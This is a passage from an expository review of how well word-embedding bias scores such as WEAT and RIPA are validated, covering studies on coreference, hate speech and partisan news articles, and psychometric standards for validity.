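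The contrast for coreference is hard to interpret because Katô and Miyao changed both the word lists used for measurement and the embeddings being measured. They altered the embeddings with expanded versions of the matched lists in one comparison and of the standard lists in the other. In the matched comparison, they therefore moved the pronouns closer to or further from the occupations that appear in WinoBias, and both the WEAT scores and the system's bias changed. In the other, they mostly moved words such as "algebra" and "poetry", which may have hardly affected how the system handles sentences about a physician and a secretary. If the system's bias barely changed, no score could have predicted it. Applying both sets of lists to the same embeddings would show how much of the improvement comes from better measurement.

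The strong correlations show that WEAT can track the effect of a deliberate change to particular words, but not that it can pick the fairest of several ready-made embeddings, which differ in many other ways. Even when the WEAT score was 0, the coreference system had an F1 gap of about 0.1, perhaps because it also learns from its own training examples.

Hate speech may be harder to predict because a hateful word doesn't always make a tweet hateful. Katô and Miyao also point out that the F1 gap may be a poor measure for this task. If an embedding links a group with hateful words, the detector should flag more tweets about that group. It then finds more of the real hate speech, which raises recall, but also wrongly flags more harmless tweets, which lowers precision. The two changes can cancel out in F1. However, the bias scores were not strongly related to precision or recall separately either,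 and the highest correlation for gender with matched lists was 0.33.

### Bias in news articles

A score could also be tested on text whose bias researchers already know. Spliethöver, Keiff and Wachsmuth (2022), in *No Word Embedding Model Is Perfect*, tried this with 520,798 articles from 47 US news outlets, grouped by political leaning. Psychological studies have found that conservatives tend to support tradition more and to be more prejudiced against some groups, so the researchers expected conservative articles to contain more bias against women than liberal ones.

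The study used four methods to train embeddings on each group of articles, then calculated the WEAT effect size for the association of men and women with career and family words. It used no other bias score, so it provides no evidence about RIPA. The first two methods in the table train vectors from scratch. The others start from BERT, and the last one averages a word's BERT vectors over many sentences to get one static vector. The final column gives the embeddings' correlation with human judgements of word similarity on one of two tests.

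| Method | Liberal | Neutral | Conservative | Conservative minus liberal | Match with human similarity judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | −0.15 | −0.17 | 0.23 | 0.38 | −0.02 to 0.07 |
| Frequency-agnostic vectors | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.55 to 0.57 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.25 to 0.48 |
| BERT averaged over sentences | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.62 to 0.65 |

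All four differences have the expected sign, but Spliethöver and colleagues consider them small because the largest possible difference is 4. That standard is unreasonable because a difference of 4 would require liberal outlets to associate women with careers, and men with family, as strongly as the score allows.

The last column shows that the word2vec vectors had almost no relation to human judgements of similarity, so their WEAT scores mean very little. Spliethöver and colleagues attribute this to the limited amount of text, but hundreds of thousands of articles should be enough to learn something about word meaning, so there may have been a fault in the training or the test. The two methods that represented meaning best gave the smallest differences between liberal and conservative articles. Perhaps the articles differ less in this respect than the psychological studies led the researchers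 to expect.

Nobody measured the bias in the articles directly, so a mismatch could be due to the embedding, WEAT or the expectation. Valentini and colleagues' shuffled text provides a stronger test because every association in it should be zero. RIPA has also been compared with counts taken directly from the text, but that comparison depends on uncertain constants.

### What would validate a scoring rule

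Li and colleagues adapt standards from psychological testing to social measures based on embeddings. They recommend several kinds of evidence, and the table shows how these apply to gender bias scores.

| Kind of evidence | What a gender bias score should do |
|---|---|
| Stability | Change little with another random seed or an equally reasonable choice of gender words |
| Convergent validity | Agree with an independent measure of the same stereotypes, such as survey ratings |
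| Discriminant and incremental validity | Reflect more than word frequency or topic, and improve predictions of the ratings when these are already known |
| Known groups | Separate words whose gender association is not in dispute |
| Predictive validity | Predict an outcome that the stereotype should affect, such as errors in a language system |

They treat stability as a precondition and the third kind of evidence as the most informative. They don't consider a correlation with human ratings sufficient, because a third factor alone can produce a correlation as high as 0.7. Word frequency could account for part of the 0.71 correlation with employment if news articles mention male-dominated occupations more often, since common words tend to lean male in WEAT even in shuffled text.

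Two regressions would test this. The first predicts the bias score from frequency and other unwanted influences, to see how much of the score they explain. The second checks whether the score still helps to predict the ratings:

rating = a + b × (bias score) + c × (log frequency) + error

If b is clearly different from zero in the expected direction, the score contains information about the ratings that frequency does not.

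Controlling for a variable can remove part of what a score is meant to measure. In Li and colleagues' example, a score for gratitude in short texts, topic variables explained 78% of the variation. But those variables came from word counts, which would include words like "thanks", so they probably captured gratitude as well as topic. Similarly, if women appear in news articles mostly in connection with fashion and men in connection with sport, controlling for topic removes part of the gender stereotype.

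Few researchers provide this kind of evidence. Li and colleagues reviewed 17 influential papers from 2020 to 2025 that proposed measures of social concepts, not only of gender bias. Eleven fully demonstrated stability, but only one demonstrated convergent validity and only one predictive validity. None fully demonstrated discriminant validity.

The same regression could compare WEAT with RIPA if it included both scores. It would need ratings for many words because the two scores have a correlation of 0.92, so each leaves only about 15% of the variance in the other unexplained.
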